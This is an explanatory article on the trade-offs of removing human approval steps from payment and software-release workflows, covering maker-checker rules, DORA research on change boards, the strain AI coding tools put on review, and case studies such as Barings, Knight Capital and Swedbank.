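# Removing human approval steps from automated business and software workflows

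## What approval steps do and how automated workflows leave them out

An approval step is a point in a workflow where an action waits until a named person allows it. Companies have long required approval before payments, securities trades and changes to the software their customers use. Computers can now complete many of these actions on their own, and organizations have often removed the person where speed matters. An ordinary payment and an ordinary code change show what a workflow loses without that person.

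### A payment with and without an approval

Suppose a manufacturer owes a supplier $4,800. If the manufacturer requires approval for payments, a clerk enters the supplier's account number, the amount and the date on the bank's payment screen and submits them. The instruction then waits in a queue until a second employee, such as a finance manager, compares it with the invoice and either releases it or sends it back. The bank pays only after the release.

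Banks call this arrangement maker-checker. One person enters a transaction, and a different person confirms it before it runs. In *How Bulk Payments and Maker-Checker Improve Financial Control*, the Indian bank Kotak adds that neither person can complete the transaction alone. It pairs the rule with an audit trail, a chronological record of everything anyone did to the payment. In the banking product described in Oracle's *Maker – Checker*, a second user with the right permissions has to authorize every operation.

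An automated workflow can handle this purchase without the clerk or the manager. The purchasing system already holds an order for $4,800, the warehouse has scanned the delivery, and the supplier's invoice arrives as data. A program compares the three, finds that they agree, and sends a payment instruction to the bank, whose own systems check the balance and pay. This is called straight-through processing. A computer handles the transaction from start to finish, and people see only the exceptions, which are cases that fail an automated rule. If the invoice had been for $48,000, the program would have stopped and put it on a clerk's worklist.

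The official definition of straight-through processing is broader than the common one. The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a body of central banks that sets standards for payment systems, defines it in *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems* as processing without re-keying or reformatting data after they are first entered. A glossary from the bank Citi defines it as processing "without manual intervention". A payment that a manager approves on screen can meet the CPMI's definition but not Citi's. So a bank that reports a high rate of straight-through processing may not have removed any approvals, depending on which definition it uses.

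### A code change with and without an approval

Suppose a developer corrects a rounding error in an online shop's checkout page. If the process includes an approval step, automated tests run on the change, and then the change waits until someone approves its release. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, documents a Python project that works this way. Checks run on every code change, a maintainer and a reviewer trigger each release together, and the release pipeline (the programs that build, test and ship the code) still stops for a manual approval before anything reaches users.

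Without the approval, the same correction can reach customers within minutes. *Continuous deployment*, an entry on Real Python, a teaching site for programmers, gives a timeline. At 14:02 the developer merges the change into the main copy of the code. By 14:03 the program has been built and has passed its tests. At 14:05 an automated job sends it to production, the systems that customers use, and at 14:06 customers have it.

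Continuous deployment means releasing every code change that passes automated tests, with no manual release decision. People often confuse it with continuous delivery, which keeps that decision as an approval step. Jez Humble's *Continuous Delivery vs Continuous Deployment* (2010) explains that under continuous delivery, any version of the software could be released at the push of a button, but the business chooses when to push it. Martin Fowler's *Continuous Delivery* makes the same distinction. Both practices can use the same automation. AWS's *Automate the entire deployment process* recommends automating every stage except manual approval, which it treats as optional.

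The term "continuous deployment" is also used loosely. AWS lists the Python project's manual approval under continuous deployment practices, although by Humble's definition a pipeline that stops for a person is doing continuous delivery. Continuous deployment can still include review by a second person. Real Python measures time from the merge, and a colleague may have read the change before then. Continuous deployment removes the decision to release and the activities around it. In the IBM explainer *What is continuous deployment?*, Smalley (2024) counts release planning and approval meetings among the things a company can then drop.

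### The rules that call for a second person

Maker-checker applies the four-eyes principle, the broader rule that at least two people must see and accept an action. (A "six-eye" rule requires three.) The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the standards that national bank supervisors work to, uses the phrase in the core principles in force since April 2024. Its examples of "checks and balances (or 'four-eyes principle')" are segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures. National regulators have adopted the wording in their own rules, and the Central Bank of the UAE's *Internal Control Framework* repeats it nearly word for word.

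The methods on that list work differently. A double signature requires two people to sign the same document. Segregation of duties divides a process between people so that no one person can start, approve and complete it. The Basel Committee wants banks to separate the functions of committing the bank to a deal, paying out its money, and keeping the accounts. An employee who could do all three could invent a borrower, send the funds and record the loan as sound.

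The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *SoD* (for "separation of duty") states that no user should have enough privileges to misuse a system alone. In its example, whoever authorizes a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. A system can enforce this statically, by making certain roles incompatible so that payroll clerks can never authorize paychecks, or dynamically, when someone tries to act. Under dynamic enforcement, any authorized user may take the first step and any *other* authorized user the second, so two colleagues can swap steps from one payment to the next. Static enforcement is stricter and needs more staff.

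Software has a version of this rule. *Separation of duties*, part of the P-SSCRM framework for managing risk in software supply chains, suggests not letting contracted developers move their own code into production.

None of this guarantees that the second person can spot a problem. NIST's definition of *dual authorization* is stricter, requiring two authorized people who can each detect an incorrect or unauthorized procedure. A manager who approves code without being able to read it would not meet that definition, even though the approval would satisfy a two-person rule.

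### Four jobs in one step

An approval step can do four jobs at once, and people who argue about approvals are often arguing about different ones.

An approval step can catch honest errors, such as when a manager notices that $4,800 has become $48,000. This works only if the manager looks at the amount, has the invoice at hand, and knows what the right figure would be.

A second person's approval can stop one person from committing fraud. A clerk who wants to pay herself must deceive a colleague or recruit one. This holds to some degree even if the colleague is not very attentive, because the clerk can't be sure of that in advance. Two people acting together can still defeat the protection. NIST's control catalogue, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, describes separation of duties as reducing the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion". G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*,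 a copy of a related control, suggests that organizations rotate the people who authorize, which makes it harder for two people to keep colluding.

An approval step makes a specific person responsible for a decision. The approver has the authority to make it, and the audit trail records their name. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets the internal-control standards for federal agencies. Its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book, describes authorization by people acting within their authority as the principal means of making sure that only valid transactions start. Riskier transactions may need approval at several levels. Banks similarly set loan approval limits, above which the decision moves to someone more senior. An automated log is a weaker substitute. It can show which program released a payment and who last changed the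 program's settings, but no person approved that particular payment.

Finally, an approval step creates a delay in which someone may notice a problem. While the instruction waits in the manager's queue, the clerk may remember that the invoice was a duplicate, or the supplier may call to say that it never changed its bank details. The definitions above do not mention this function, and it may be the easiest to lose for that reason, since an hour in a queue looks like pure waste on a process chart. Sometimes the delay is wasteful, and in its control on dual authorization, NIST tells organizations to consider the risk of requiring two people when a situation demands an immediate response.

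### What a replacement keeps

The manufacturer has now replaced its finance manager with the program that matches invoice, order and delivery. The program is probably better than the manager at catching typing errors. GAO considers automated controls generally more reliable than manual ones because they are less exposed to human error. But if the clerk can still edit supplier records, she could replace the supplier's account number with her own. The amounts would still agree, so the program would approve the payment and the money would leave within seconds. She would not have to deceive a colleague, nobody's name would be on the approval, and there would be no pause in which the supplier could call.

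Other replacements would lose other things:

| Replacement for the manager | Honest errors | Fraud by the clerk | A person who answers for the payment | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program matching invoice, order and delivery | Catches most wrong amounts | Stops it only if the clerk cannot edit the records | No | None |
| 24-hour wait with no reviewer | Depends on someone happening to look | Depends on someone happening to look | No | Yes |
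| Manager's review of a sample the next day | Finds some, after payment | Finds some, after payment, and may deter | Only for the sample | None |

The company could close the gap without bringing the manager back if it gave someone other than the clerk control of supplier records. This would again be segregation of duties, applied to the data behind the payment instead of the payment itself. GAO allows such substitutions. When an agency cannot practically separate duties, for example because it has too few staff, its managers must design an alternative control for the same risk. Auditors use the term "compensating control" for a different safeguard accepted in place of one that a rule would normally require.

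In software, automated tests likewise offer little protection against a developer who can rewrite both the program and the tests. AWS's guidance addresses a related risk by keeping everyone out of the production environment, so that nobody can insert code or settings while a change is moving through the pipeline. This does not stop a change that was already malicious when it entered the pipeline.

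### Before the action or after it

GAO sorts controls by timing. A preventive control acts before an unwanted event to prevent it, and a detective control finds the event afterwards so that someone can correct it. An approval step is preventive, while the monthly comparison of a company's books with its bank statements and the next-day sample in the table are detective.

Software teams use controls that stop a bad change and controls that reverse it. The pipelines in AWS's *Deploy changes with automation* (2022) can halt before a change reaches production or automatically roll the system back to its state before the change. The professions differ in which kind they emphasize, though. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first because they generally cost less and are effective against fraud and improper payments, and its 2025 revision put new emphasis on that priority. AWS's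 *Implement change* describes the ability to roll back without disrupting customers as critical to a reliable service.

Much of this difference comes from what each profession can undo. Under a detective control, a mistake can cause harm that builds up until someone corrects it and harm that no correction can undo. The faulty checkout page causes mostly the first kind. If the new version breaks the page at 14:06 and a rollback restores the old one at 14:10, the shop has lost four minutes of sales. Faster detection would reduce that loss, which is why GAO ties the value of a detective control to how promptly someone corrects the mistake.

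A payment, by contrast, can be hard to undo. The CPMI defines final settlement as an "irrevocable and unconditional" transfer, and treats it as a legally defined moment. Before that moment, a transfer may be provisional, meaning one of the parties keeps a right to revoke it. After it, the $4,800 belongs to whoever received it, and the manufacturer can only ask for it back or go to court. Discovering the mistake a minute later may be hardly better than discovering it the next week, unless the money is still in an account that somebody can freeze. GAO advises managers who cannot put a preventive control in place to strengthen and speed up detective controls, but once a payment is final, those controls mostly protect later payments.

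Whether an action can be reversed, however, doesn't depend only on whether it involves software or money. A rollback restores the old program, but it doesn't recall the emails that the faulty version sent or make a leaked password secret again. The point at which a transfer becomes final depends on law and on the payment system's rules, so the people who write those rules can change it. The one-day settlement cycle for securities, for example, shortened the time before a trade becomes final. The less time there is between an instruction and its final effect, the more important the steps before the instruction goes out become.

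An organization that removes an approval step for speed usually has to guess which of the four jobs the approver was doing, and may not get good evidence until something fails. It is unclear whether the organization then restores the approval, and in what form. It might require approval for every action or only for some, replace it with an automated check or a mandatory wait, change who bears the loss, or continue without it.

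## The case for removing approvals from software delivery

Software teams have the most developed argument for removing an approval step, and it keeps a second person in the process. Its best-known advocates are Jez Humble, a software engineer who helped develop continuous delivery, Nicole Forsgren, the researcher who led the surveys behind much of the evidence, and the author Gene Kim. Together they asked thousands of technical staff how their teams release software. The surveys grew into the DevOps Research and Assessment program, known as DORA. (DevOps is a movement to bring together the people who write software and the people who run it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act shares the acronym but is unrelated.)

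Advocates of removing approvals object to approval by people outside the development team. In many companies, an outside group called a change advisory board has to approve changes before release. Forrester's *The New Change Management* describes the classic form, in which a developer files a request and then appears before a board that meets biweekly. In *Continuous Delivery Sounds Great, but Will It Work Here?*, Humble writes that many companies' safeguards "amount to theater", with spreadsheets, checklists and meetings that show people followed the process but do little to reduce risk. He accepts that traditional risk management can work when people do it well, but claims that continuous delivery is at least as effective and lets a company release more often.

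The other complaint, which DORA makes in its current guidance, is that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. A teammate who works on the same code every day probably does, so DORA recommends that a teammate approve each change while the team is still developing it. This keeps three of an approval step's four jobs, but the company loses the wait before the board meets and an outsider who might know what other teams are about to release.

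### From commit to production

In 2005, Humble and his colleagues at the consultancy ThoughtWorks worked on a project where it took weeks to get a new version into a full test environment, and the first release to customers took a whole weekend, according to Continuous Delivery's *Patterns*. The team replaced the manual work with scripts and cut deployment time to under an hour. Such scripts became known as a deployment pipeline, which *The Deployment Pipeline* (2010) describes as a "sequence of gates". At each gate a program runs checks, and a failed check stops the change.

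The developer who corrects a rounding error in a shop's checkout page first has the change peer reviewed. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) describes two ways to do this: two developers write the change together, or a teammate reads it before it joins the main copy of the code. The team's development platform records who approved it. Under continuous deployment, this review is the last time the change waits for a person. The team can also set limits that apply even to an approved change, such as a block on anything that would push storage costs above a threshold.

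The commit stage follows, and Ford lists its checks in *Continuous Delivery 1of3 Deployment Pipelines*. A program compiles the code, runs unit tests on small pieces of it, and analyzes the source for known kinds of mistake. A unit test might confirm that 7.5% tax on a $9.99 item comes to 75 cents. If everything passes, the program assembles a package that later stages will use unchanged. The commit stage should take a few minutes. If it fails, the team fixes the problem before anyone adds more work.

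Functional tests then run the assembled program to check that it does what the business asked for, such as letting a customer fill a basket, pay and get a receipt. Next the pipeline installs the package in staging, an environment that closely resembles the one customers use. The same scripts will install the same package in production, so this step tests the installation as well as the program. Ford's pipeline also has a user acceptance test before staging. A team that practices continuous deployment has to automate that test or run it separately.

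Once the package is in production, a smoke test confirms that the program is running and can reach the databases and services it depends on. Monitoring then tracks errors, and if they rise, the team rolls the change back or releases a fix. Many companies also release a change to a small share of users first.

Automated stages catch only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to test for. If a developer misunderstands a tax rule and writes the unit test from the same misunderstanding, the change will pass every automated stage, and only the teammate reviewing it could notice the error. The argument therefore depends on good tests and attentive colleagues, and both take work. HP's printer firmware division, one of Humble's examples, spent three years on the transition, building a hardware simulator and a large set of automated tests for a team of 400. Development costs fell by about 40%,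 but Humble stresses that this took large and continuing investment. His advice is to build the tests as well as abolish the approval board.

Companies that do make the investment can release changes faster than any board could approve them. By 2011 Amazon was releasing a change every 11.6 seconds on average. The online marketplace Etsy kept an approval step within such a system because card-security rules require someone other than the author to approve a change. Etsy separated the systems that handle card data from everything else and gave them to one team, whose technical lead approves each change. The rest of the process is automatic.

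### Fifty changes or one

Much of the case rests on batch size, the number of changes in one release. Humble argues that frequent releases are safer because each contains less. Suppose that every change has a 1.6% chance of causing an incident, independently of the others, and that a team releases 50 changes every Friday. The chance that at least one causes an incident is

1 − (1 − 0.016)^50 ≈ 0.55

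or about 55%. When the service breaks, the team has 50 suspects to search. In about 19% of weeks the release contains two or more faults, so removing the first one doesn't restore the service. The team could roll back the whole release, but then it withdraws dozens of good changes along with the bad ones. If it had released each change when it was ready, the failure would usually have followed directly after the change that caused it, and a rollback would have cost only that change.

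Fifty changes at 1.6% produce 0.8 incidents a week on average, however the team groups them. If the faults are independent, small releases therefore make incidents shorter but not rarer. To make them rarer, small releases would have to improve the changes themselves or the way the team installs them. Humble gives a reason to expect better installation, since frequent deployment forces teams to simplify and automate the procedure. Searching a release of 50 changes also takes fewer tests than it might seem, because a team that can reproduce the failure can remove half the changes, test again, and find a single faulty change in about six rounds.

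A board might also lower the 1.6% rate of faulty changes. If it stopped one in four of them, the rate would fall to 1.2%, the chance of a bad Friday to 45%, and the average number of incidents to 0.6 a week. Some companies would accept slower releases and harder searches in return. So the batch-size argument is not decisive unless boards catch very little.

### What the DORA surveys measured

The first evidence that approvals catch very little came from a December 2013 survey with more than 9,200 responses from 110 countries. Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014) found that performance was lower where teams needed external approval to deploy, and higher where they relied on peer review. External approval made no difference to how fast teams restored service and had a negligible effect on the number of failed changes. Humble summarized the findings in Continuous Delivery's *The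 2014 State of DevOps Report is Here!* (2014), writing that outside boards significantly affect throughput "while doing almost nothing to improve stability".

DORA studied the question again in 2019, with almost 1,000 respondents. Those whose organizations required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. Those with a clear understanding of their approval process, whatever it was, were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower change failure rate, the share of releases that harm the service and need a fix. The data also supported DORA's hypothesis that extra approvals slow the process, which leads teams to release larger batches less often, and that more of these releases then fail. DORA therefore advises companies against adding approvals in response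 to failures, which it expects to "make things worse".

The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence against approval boards than it seems. DORA sorts teams by four measures: how often they deploy, how long a change takes to reach production, how quickly they restore service, and how often their changes fail. The first two measure speed, and waiting for a board almost by definition lengthens the time a change takes to reach production. Low performers also made up only 12% of the sample, so even under the assumption least favorable to boards, fewer than a third of respondents with formal approval were low performers.

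The finding on failure rates matters more for safety, but the survey measured those rates crudely. Respondents chose from bands, the lowest of which was 0–15%. The median answer for elite, high and medium performers was in that lowest band, while the median for low performers was 46–60%. If an approval board had halved a team's failure rate from 4% to 2%, the team's answer would have stayed the same.

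Change failure rate had been a problematic measure from the start. In the 2014 data, it did not correlate with any specific practice, including external boards and the automated testing and version control that the researchers recommend. Harvey (2026), in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*, recalls that it also did not fit statistically with the other three measures that year. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) describes it as a consistent outlier. In 2024 DORA added a second measure of instability, the share of deployments that are unplanned work to fix problems.

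The sample is also limited, because DORA recruited people through mailing lists, social media and its own contacts. It acknowledges that it probably reached mainly organizations already familiar with DevOps. Respondents who had adopted DevOps practices may have been inclined to rate them well.

### A million changes at UK financial firms

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, had better data on failures. For *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), it collected operational figures from 23 banks, insurers and other firms, and full logs of changes and incidents from four more. The data covered over a million changes made in 2019.

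| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Share causing an incident |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | Over 1 million | 1.6% |
| Major changes | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |

The overall rate of 1.6% does not quite fit the incident counts. At that rate, a million changes would cause 16,000 incidents, but the FCA gives 13,767 in its findings and "nearly 20,000" in its annex on methods. The lower count may cover only the 23 firms that supplied summary figures. At the reported average of 35,000 changes each, those firms made about 805,000 changes, and 13,767 incidents would be 1.7% of that. The higher count may also include the four firms that handed over their logs. Dividing the two counts by a million gives 1.4% and 2%, so 1.6% is a reasonable middle figure. Across that range, the 50-change release has about a 50% to 64% chance of causing an incident.

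Firms usually send major changes to a change advisory board. The boards in the FCA's sample approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. The FCA questioned whether such boards work as a safeguard and suggested that many perform more of a "flight control" role. That coordination has some value, since two sound changes can still cause an outage if different teams release them on the same night. DORA recommends that boards keep coordinating teams and advise on business trade-offs after they stop approving individual changes.

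Other parts of the FCA's review partly support frequent releases. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had better results overall, measured by the number, severity and length of the incidents their changes caused. But firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year also did better than firms with newer ones. Firms that described more of their development as DevOps had a slightly higher failure rate, although the FCA considered the sample too small to be conclusive. The FCA also groups peer review, which is central to DORA's alternative, with manual testing as prone to human error.

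The incident rates alone are weak evidence of how well boards work. Major changes failed more than twice as often as changes in general despite the extra scrutiny, but firms scrutinize them because they are risky, and nobody knows how often they would have failed without a board. Emergency changes, which get faster approval, failed slightly less often than average, but their failures may be undercounted. An emergency change often responds to an incident that is already open, and the FCA notes that staff may not log a new one when the repair goes wrong.

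### Whether boards cause failures or follow them

A company may set up an approval board in response to a bad outage. A survey the next year would then find both a board and a poor record at that company, even if the board was helping. DORA warns in its 2019 report that organizations often respond to release problems by adding heavier approvals, which is also a reason to expect the correlation it found between approvals and poor performance. Company size could also contribute to that correlation. DORA found that organizations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, and suggested both heavyweight processes and tightly coupled systems as reasons. A company whose systems all depend on one another will have more failures and need more coordination, whatever its board does.

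Approvals could lead to failures by making batches larger, so DORA can argue that it tested a mechanism as well as a correlation. This is only partly convincing, because all the survey answers came from one point in time. A firm might create an approval board, release rarely and suffer failures all because its system is fragile, and its survey responses would look the same. Removing the board from randomly chosen teams would help to separate these explanations, but DORA considers such experiments impractical because companies won't sacrifice profits to serve as a control group.

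A better reply is that a board takes up every team's time, so a company should have some reason to think it prevents failures, and researchers who looked for that benefit have not found it. A separate Forrester survey found that sending all changes to a board did not correlate with better availability, better business results or a lower failure rate. Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report* found that change management was most effective at firms with more automation and less rigid, less manual approval. Both relied on what respondents said about their own organizations, so they share some of DORA's weaknesses.

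Forrester also found that *effective* change management correlated strongly with availability. It disagrees that the DORA research proves companies need no approval process. It believes the research compares centralized with decentralized approval.

Even a board that rejects nothing could prevent failures, because developers who expect hard questions may test more thoroughly or never submit a weak proposal. For boards that approved nearly everything, even a modest number of rejections could matter. Suppose boards reviewed all of the roughly 68,000 major changes that firms deployed, and that these were 90% of what teams proposed. The boards would have rejected about 7,500 others. If one in ten of those would have caused an incident, the boards prevented about 750 incidents, compared with the 2,600 that major changes did cause. These assumptions are invented, but they are consistent with a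 90% approval rate.

Critics of boards can answer that peer review should also deter careless work, and sooner, because developers face their reviewers every day. A company could test its board's effect by counting the proposals that teams withdrew or amended after the board's questions. If there were almost none, the board would probably be doing little besides scheduling.

The evidence is fairly strong that a board should not approve every routine change. There is much weaker evidence that boards make software less stable, and little evidence about rare changes that could cause an outage across a whole bank. DORA's guidance allows these changes to be treated differently, since it advises teams to flag high-risk changes early and give them additional scrutiny.

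### More code for the same reviewers

This case for peer review dates from a time when people wrote nearly all the code. AI coding tools have since increased the number of changes that someone has to read. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the number of changes merged each month at Spotify more than doubled. The company reviewed its controls and changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity, the kinds of safeguard that DORA prefers to outside approval.

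In 2019 DORA reported, for the sixth year in a row, that speed and stability improve together. Its findings on AI are different. From a 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, DORA (2025) concludes that AI improves throughput but often reduces stability. In *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, Harvey and DeBellis (2025) describe AI as an amplifier that makes strong teams better and adds to the problems of struggling ones. The size of the effect is hard to judge. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that the 2025 report expresses changes in standard deviations from the mean, and called the improvements real but not huge. The 2024 report measured the outcomes differently, so the two years' results are hard to compare.

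DORA followed with a report in May 2026 on the financial return from AI-assisted development. The blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) cites three figures from the report: incidents per pull request (a proposed code change) up 242%, monthly incidents up nearly 60%, and a modeled change failure rate that rises from 5% to 6%. The first two are hard to reconcile if they describe the same teams. Together they imply that the number of pull requests fell by about half, but the post also reports that teams were completing more work.

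The modest rise in the failure rate from 5% to 6% may be the more useful number, because the number of failures also depends on how many changes a team makes. A team that made 100 changes a month at a 5% failure rate had five failures. If AI doubles its output and the rate rises to 6%, it has twelve. Better tests and faster rollbacks would limit the damage from each failure, but the team would still have more than twice as many to deal with.

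Peer review now faces pressure similar to what change advisory boards once faced. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a JetBrains report in which teams describe pressure on reviews and concerns about reliability. *AI is an Amplifier* (Harvey, 2026) lists code review among the bottlenecks that engineering leaders must move beyond. But *DOP 365* (DevOps Paradox, 2026), a podcast on DORA's May report, summarizes the report as warning that organizations without strong reviews amplify chaos when they adopt AI. A team whose reviewers can't keep up can slow its releases, review less carefully, or let some changes through without a teammate's approval. DORA's research on change advisory boards offers little support for the last option, because it compared peer review with outside approval, not with the absence of human review.

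## The case for requiring two people

DORA's surveys measured how often software releases fail, which mostly reflects honest mistakes. Auditors, bank supervisors and security engineers who defend two-person rules worry more about what a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password could do alone. A second person may be worth requiring to guard against those threats even if she almost never catches a typing error. The same reasoning underlies both the card-security rules that led Etsy to keep an approval step and the way auditors apply the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on corporate financial reporting.

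### How an inattentive checker can stop a thief

Suppose a busy finance manager approves all of a clerk's payments but properly examines only one in 20. She will find about 5% of the clerk's honest errors. If the clerk tries to steal through 50 false payments, however, every one of them has to get past her. The chance that she examines none of the 50 is

0.95^50 ≈ 0.08

so there is a 92% chance that she looks closely at one or more. This assumes that the clerk can't predict which payments she will examine, and that she would recognize a false one. Against a single large theft she does no better than against a single typing error, so large payments need a more careful check.

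The clerk could try to recruit the manager instead, but asking is dangerous because she might refuse, and she would then know about the plan. If she agrees, each of them can expose the other for as long as the evidence exists.

Requiring a second person also limits what an intruder can do with a stolen account. RBS's *Roles in Bankline*, a guide to the bank's online service for businesses, lists "payment raiser" and "payment approver" as separate roles. If a company gives these roles to different people, an intruder with the raiser's password still needs the approver's password, or an approver who approves the payment without checking it. The protection is weaker if one administrator can create users and assign roles, because an intruder with that administrator's password can create a user for each role.

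Finally, a named approver has to answer for the decision afterwards, which gives her a reason to ask questions first. Adding approvers can weaken this effect, since each may assume another has checked. Three people approved Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders in 2020. The argument from accountability is therefore stronger when each approver has something specific to check.

### Barings

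Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed in February 1995 after one employee hid enormous trading losses. The official UK account is the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995).

Nick Leeson was both head trader and general manager of Barings' futures subsidiary in Singapore, so he made the deals and also controlled the back office, the staff who record and settle them. Barings had authorized him to profit from price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which its management considered low-risk, but he bet on the direction of Japanese shares and bonds. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), a summary of the inquiry, explains that controlling both trading and the back office let him alter the records of his trades and put the losses in secret accounts.

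The hidden losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994. By February 27, 1995 they had reached £827 million. Closing out the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million, more than twice the whole group's recorded capital of about £350 million.

An internal audit warned Barings about this weakness in August 1994 and called for Leeson to stop supervising the accounting in Singapore immediately, according to The Independent. Chancellor Kenneth Clarke told Parliament when he presented the inquiry that Barings had failed to implement the auditors' recommendation (Hansard, 1995). Barings would probably have survived if it had done so that August. The Reserve Bank of Australia judged that even the much larger loss at the end of December might not have brought the bank down.

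An independent back office could have compared Leeson's reports with the exchanges' records. To keep his losses secret for more than two years, he would have had to deceive or recruit the people who did that work. The inquiry listed clear segregation of duties among its five main lessons for managers and called it fundamental to any effective control system. The website of the auditors' institute IIA Australia carries a similar argument, that institutions should respect the "time tested fundamentals" of internal control.

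But other people at Barings could also have stopped Leeson, and they didn't. London sent Singapore the money to cover his losses without independently checking his requests. Managers apparently believed they were lending over £300 million to clients, though those clients had put up only about £31 million in collateral. Coopers & Lybrand Singapore, the subsidiary's outside auditor, considered its controls satisfactory. Nobody at the bank accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities throughout 1994. Without access to the exchanges' records and without reporting to a manager other than Leeson, a second person in Singapore might have been as ineffective as the people in London.

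### When the second person joins in

A case at Punjab National Bank, a large, majority state-owned Indian bank, suggests how long colluding employees can defeat a two-person rule. The evidence comes from *The Government of India v Nirav Deepak Modi* (2022), a Westminster Magistrates' Court judgment on whether Britain could extradite a jeweler accused of defrauding the bank.

Punjab National Bank issued letters of undertaking, guarantees that let a customer borrow from a foreign bank. A branch head had to approve each one. Staff then sent a message to the foreign bank over SWIFT, the interbank messaging network, and entered the guarantee in Punjab National's central records. The foreign bank released the money based on the message alone, so employees who sent the message but skipped the entry could commit Punjab National to a debt that its own records didn't show.

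Bank investigators counted more than 1,200 such guarantees for Modi's group between 2011 and 2017. When the scheme came to light, 150 of them were outstanding, worth about $1 billion. The judge found evidence on which a court could convict Modi of conspiring with bank officials, but did not rule on his guilt. His lawyers maintained that the bank knew about the lending and had approved it. In March 2026, a higher court refused to reopen his extradition appeal, according to *Nirav Modi application to reopen extradition appeal refused* (2026), a notice from 3 Raymond Buildings, the chambers of two barristers who acted for India.

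The arrangement ended after Gokulnath Shetty, the official who issued the guarantees, retired in May 2017. When Modi's firms asked for new guarantees in January 2018, another manager wanted cash covering the full amount. The firms had been using new loans to repay old ones, and they replied that they would default without fresh credit.

If the allegations are true, the need for accomplices did not prevent a fraud that lasted about six years. But it did make the fraud depend on particular people staying in their jobs, which is a reason to rotate approvers. The bank also needed a control that didn't depend on approvers, such as blocking any SWIFT message without a matching entry in its records.

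### Knight Capital

The US broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million on August 1, 2012 because of an error that lasted about 45 minutes. Regulators did not accuse anyone of fraud, so the case is relevant to whether two-person review prevents honest mistakes. The argument for requiring two people is weaker for such mistakes than for fraud.

The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight used software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight began installing new code on July 27, a few servers at a time, to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange program starting on August 1. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the eight servers.

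That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to detect when an order was complete. Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function. The new code also reused the flag that had switched Power Peg on. When flagged orders arrived on August 1, seven servers processed them correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders to the market. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold another $3.15 billion short.

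People who favor the four-eyes principle can cite Knight, which did not require a second technician to review the installation. It had no written procedure for such a review, although other groups at the firm had written procedures for deploying code. The SEC concluded that a "simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and averted the disaster. The check would have been easy for a person, since each of the eight servers either had the new code or didn't.

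Advocates of automation think a script should have done this manual task, because it could have installed the code on all eight servers, compared them afterwards and reported any difference. Other facts in the order support this reading. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the Power Peg error, but nobody acted on them. Senior staff then saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring tool didn't display that limit, raised no alarm and could not stop the orders. Much of the SEC's legal case concerned missing automatic limits, and its requirement for a written double-check was only one of several measures it thought could have helped.

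Some facts in the order are awkward for advocates of automation too. Staff tried to roll back the release by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well. Knight had installed the code in stages, but this gave little protection because the orders that triggered the fault didn't arrive until August 1. A script can also miss a server if somebody leaves that server off its list.

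A second technician or a good script would probably have found the missed server, but neither would have limited the damage from a different fault in the same program. An automatic cap on Knight's total position could have limited that damage, whether a person or a script installed the code. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, to settle the agency's first enforcement action under its rule on brokers' access to markets.

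### Swedbank

Knight had no review procedure, but Swedbank, Sweden's largest banking group by number of customers, had one that its staff bypassed. On April 28, 2022, they changed a central IT system so that the bank could report information required under new EU sanctions against Russia, and someone entered the wrong settings by hand.

The error stopped about 1.7 million deposit transactions and left almost 960,000 customers with incorrect balances. About 160,000 of them couldn't make payments. Repairs then delayed another 2.1 million payments and doubled some customers' cash deposits. The bank had verified the balances by early on April 30 but didn't resolve all the technical errors until May 4.

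*Remark and administrative fine* (2023), by Sweden's financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen, describes the steps that the bank's staff bypassed. The bank's change advisory board should have approved the change, because staff made it outside the usual maintenance period. They made it without a formal request, a risk assessment or a recovery plan. They also didn't tell the system's supplier they were going ahead, though the supplier had earlier expressed uncertainty about the change.

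Finansinspektionen fined Swedbank SEK 850 million (about $85 million). Swedbank argued that its procedures were adequate and its controls normally worked. The regulator replied that a bank must also make sure staff follow its procedures, and none of Swedbank's controls had caught the deviation.

Critics think the supervisor enforced the wrong thing. Long (2023), in *This $80m Banking Incident shows that Change Controls don't work*, calls the supervisor's position "self-referential logic" because it holds that the bank broke the rules by not following a process it had promised to follow. He argues that a fully documented change can still be dangerous, and cites the FCA's evidence that UK boards rarely reject changes. Long's company, Kosli, sells software that automates change controls, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. He recommends smaller changes and monitoring that detects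 unauthorized ones.
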